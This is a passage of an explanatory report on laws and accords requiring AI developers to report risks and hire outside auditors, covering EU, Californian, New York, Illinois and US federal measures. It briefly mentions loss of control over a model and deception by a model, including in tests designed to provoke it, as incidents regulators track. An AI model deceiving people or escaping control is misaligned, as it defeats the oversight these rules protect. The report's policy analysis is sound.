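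These duties were originally to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An amendment this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products.

### The reports that California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

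The law firm ZwillGen explains that with each new model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and that evidence depends heavily on what companies are required to report.

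So far the reporting threshold looks too high. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met it, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Under Illinois's similar law, for example, a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk, and not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Much of what the public knows about this year's incidents therefore comes from reports companies chose to publish.

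New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds it very similar to California's SB 53 in scope and substance. Neither state requires an audit. New York omits California's whistleblower protections but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's limit of $1 million.

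### Outside assessment in some cases

The EU's AI Act requires a few kinds of high-risk system to be assessed by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Biometric systems, such as software that infers people's emotions, need this assessment unless the provider has fully applied the official European technical standards, so they always need it where those standards don't exist yet. AI in a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, goes through that product's usual procedure. Credit scoring needs no notified body, even though wrongly refusing someone credit can do more harm than misreading their emotions.

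For biometric systems, the notified body reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. It therefore has access to far more than the certifier of a management system would see. But the provider picks the notified body and pays its fees, so notified bodies have some of the incentives that Gujarat's auditors had.

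General-purpose models, like the one behind the lender's chatbot, come under separate EU rules that began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models.

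The commitment has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without evaluators if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could easily apply to a developer that made a real effort to find one.

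The code also calls for appropriate access but does not define it. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Section 10(d) requires a company to hire a third-party auditor every year if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies if that is later.

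The auditor examines whether the developer complied with section 10 as a whole. Under that section, the developer has to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a transparency report with each new model;
- send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

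The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will examine frameworks that are newly required by law.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show that it is competent, including through experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that gets free use of a developer's models has one.

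The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies. The Act doesn't mention interviews or queries to the models, so an auditor would be wise to write both into her contract.

Her report has to contain seven things:

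1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible and whether they have enough authority;
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit;
5. how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
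6. the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the state's attorney general. It may remove information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

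### How much would the Illinois audit catch?

Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for biological-weapons risks before every release. The developer releases 12 models in a year, tests 11 and skips the most capable one to meet a deadline. The Act doesn't define "substantially complied", so one auditor might count 11 out of 12 and decide that the developer did, while another might decide that the missing test was the one that mattered. Both should list the skipped test as a material deviation, so readers should start with the second part of the auditor's report.

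The developer also writes most of the criteria. The Act lists ten topics for the framework but sets no minimum standard for any of them. If one developer promises to run its safety filters on all traffic, another promises to run them "where appropriate", and both leave contractors' chats unfiltered for eleven months, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the second gets a better audit result despite having the same gap in its safeguards.

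Developers therefore have a reason to promise less. The Act weakens this incentive a little, since the frameworks are public and a developer that materially changes its own must publish a justification within 30 days. A good auditor might also report, as an internal controls problem, that nobody kept a list of where the filters ran. But the recommendations concern compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

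Section 10 includes the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could conclude that she has to examine a developer's claim that its risk of catastrophe is "low", which would make the audit tougher. Cotra would doubt that anyone can audit such a claim yet. An auditor who wants to be hired again could instead check only that the developer had some basis for the claim.

State officials may not see everything the auditor wrote. DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The attorney general and the agency can ask for access, but the developer's redactions still apply. The Act exempts any unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests the legislature expected them to obtain full copies sometimes. The developer has to keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The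 attorney general could probably demand it as evidence in a lawsuit, but the redactions might hide the grounds for suing.

The Act also doesn't address drafts. The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, and section 10 doesn't stop the developer from commenting on earlier versions or replacing the auditor halfway through. METR published both of its reviews of the March report on Claude Opus 4.6, so readers could see what Anthropic had changed, but Illinois doesn't require such disclosure.

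The fines are low. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement risks up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with access to internal records would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine could cost a developer about as much as such an audit. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

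Anthropic has proposed something stricter in several respects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the company's June framework, which would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and the right to reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators, rather than the developer, would publish the review. They would also judge whether the redactions were appropriate, whether the redactions mattered, and whether the developer had rated its risks correctly. Anthropic already works with METR on similar terms, so such a law would probably cost it less than it would cost its competitors. This advantage doesn't make the proposal worse, though, and Illinois could add the rule on redactions fairly easily.

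### Who will do the audits?

California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported.

Under SB 813, a state agency must set rules by 1 January 2028 for designating some auditors as "independent verification organisations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fees don't depend on the results. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each organisation must report its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature every year.

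The version of the law before the committee in July would have set up a commission to write safety standards for AI systems. Under the final law, the agency instead sets criteria for auditors, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so customers will have to compare two auditors' methods before they can compare their verdicts.

An audit could still help a company in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early draft, a certified developer sued for injury would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This seems better, because a near-automatic defence would have given developers a reason to hire the most lenient auditor.

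The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with state law without registering, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law drops that restriction but keeps a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

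Illinois's first audits can start on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's register has to open. Illinois developers will therefore have to choose auditors without much help from the criteria or the register.

Virginia is further behind. Its SB 384, also enacted this year, directs state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have.

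### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies. Six have signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to "monitor model safety", and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that date to review its compliance, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline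 for external auditor*.

The accord will put auditors in place a year before Illinois does, but it requires less of them. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. They will also start before the standards are due. An auditor hired on 31 December may have no agreed criteria for a month, in which case the company will write the criteria itself. Depending on the contract, "monitoring" could mean an audit, an evaluation or ordinary consulting.

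The board review is useful because directors can ask the auditor questions that she can't answer in public. But the wording "will aim to" allows a meeting in March, and a committee that relies on management's summary would again have only the lender's own account, as it did with the original report. The committee should ask to meet the auditor without management present, as it would with the head of internal audit.

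### Who chooses the auditor in the newest bills?

The December 2026 bills differ from Illinois's law mainly in who picks the auditor. On 7 December, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced California's ASSURE Act, under which the state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This comes closer than any of the other rules to the random assignment that worked in Gujarat. The act would also fix some of the gaps in SB 53 by requiring developers to report incidents like this summer's within 24 hours.

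The state could also act on the evaluators' findings. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A second bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports, independently verified, on how developers divide their computing power among safety, research and customers. These reports would be well suited to an audit because computing power can be measured.

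According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

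None of the three would override stronger state laws, but an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would also have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. If Congress passed it as written, Illinois's audits might never begin. Illinois has prepared for a less disruptive outcome, in which a developer may follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal audit and reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

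### When a regulator can demand the evidence

An auditor can see only what her contract or the law requiring the audit allows. A regulator with investigative powers can choose which company to investigate and what to examine, and the company can't replace the regulator the following year.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, using an interface or the source code. It can order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the lender's credit-scoring model, national authorities would do this work once the rules on high-risk systems apply.

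The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces no law specific to AI safety, but it can investigate most companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. A developer that refused to let an embedded evaluator read its internal messages might still have to give them to the FTC.

Regulators' investigative powers don't replace audits. An investigation usually starts with a suspicion, and a regulator that hasn't investigated a company has given no assurance about it. Regulators can also miss problems in documents they already hold, as New York City's consumer and worker protection department did. Investigations and audits work best together, since a published audit can give a regulator reason to investigate.

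### What happens if the self-report is false?

A false statement can be illegal even where no audit is required. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that gives authorities or a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. This part of the Act covers what a company tells officials, so it would not apply to the lender's quarterly report to its own managers unless the lender sent that report to an authority.

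California and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk. Both states exempt a statement only if it was made in good faith and was also reasonable in the circumstances. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes this exception in California's law. Suppose a developer wrongly announces that its filters cover all traffic. If its engineers had tried to list every group of users but missed one because of a faulty record, the exception would probably apply. If nobody had ever made a list, the managers might still have sincerely believed the claim, but it would be harder to call it reasonable.

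The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, because in the FTC's view the company lacked the evidence to support the claim. For a first offence the FTC often gets an order to stop rather than a fine, but violating that order can be expensive. The FTC could act against a US lender that told customers "a person reviews every refusal" over the 250 refusals that nobody reviewed, even if the head of personal lending believed what he wrote. It could also act against a company that falsely advertised that it had kept to the White House accord, although the accord is voluntary.

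This gives companies reasons both to hire auditors and to avoid them. An audit can show that a claim was reasonable when the company made it. But if the auditor reports that the filters miss a group of users and the company later repeats the claim, the company can hardly argue that it acted in good faith.
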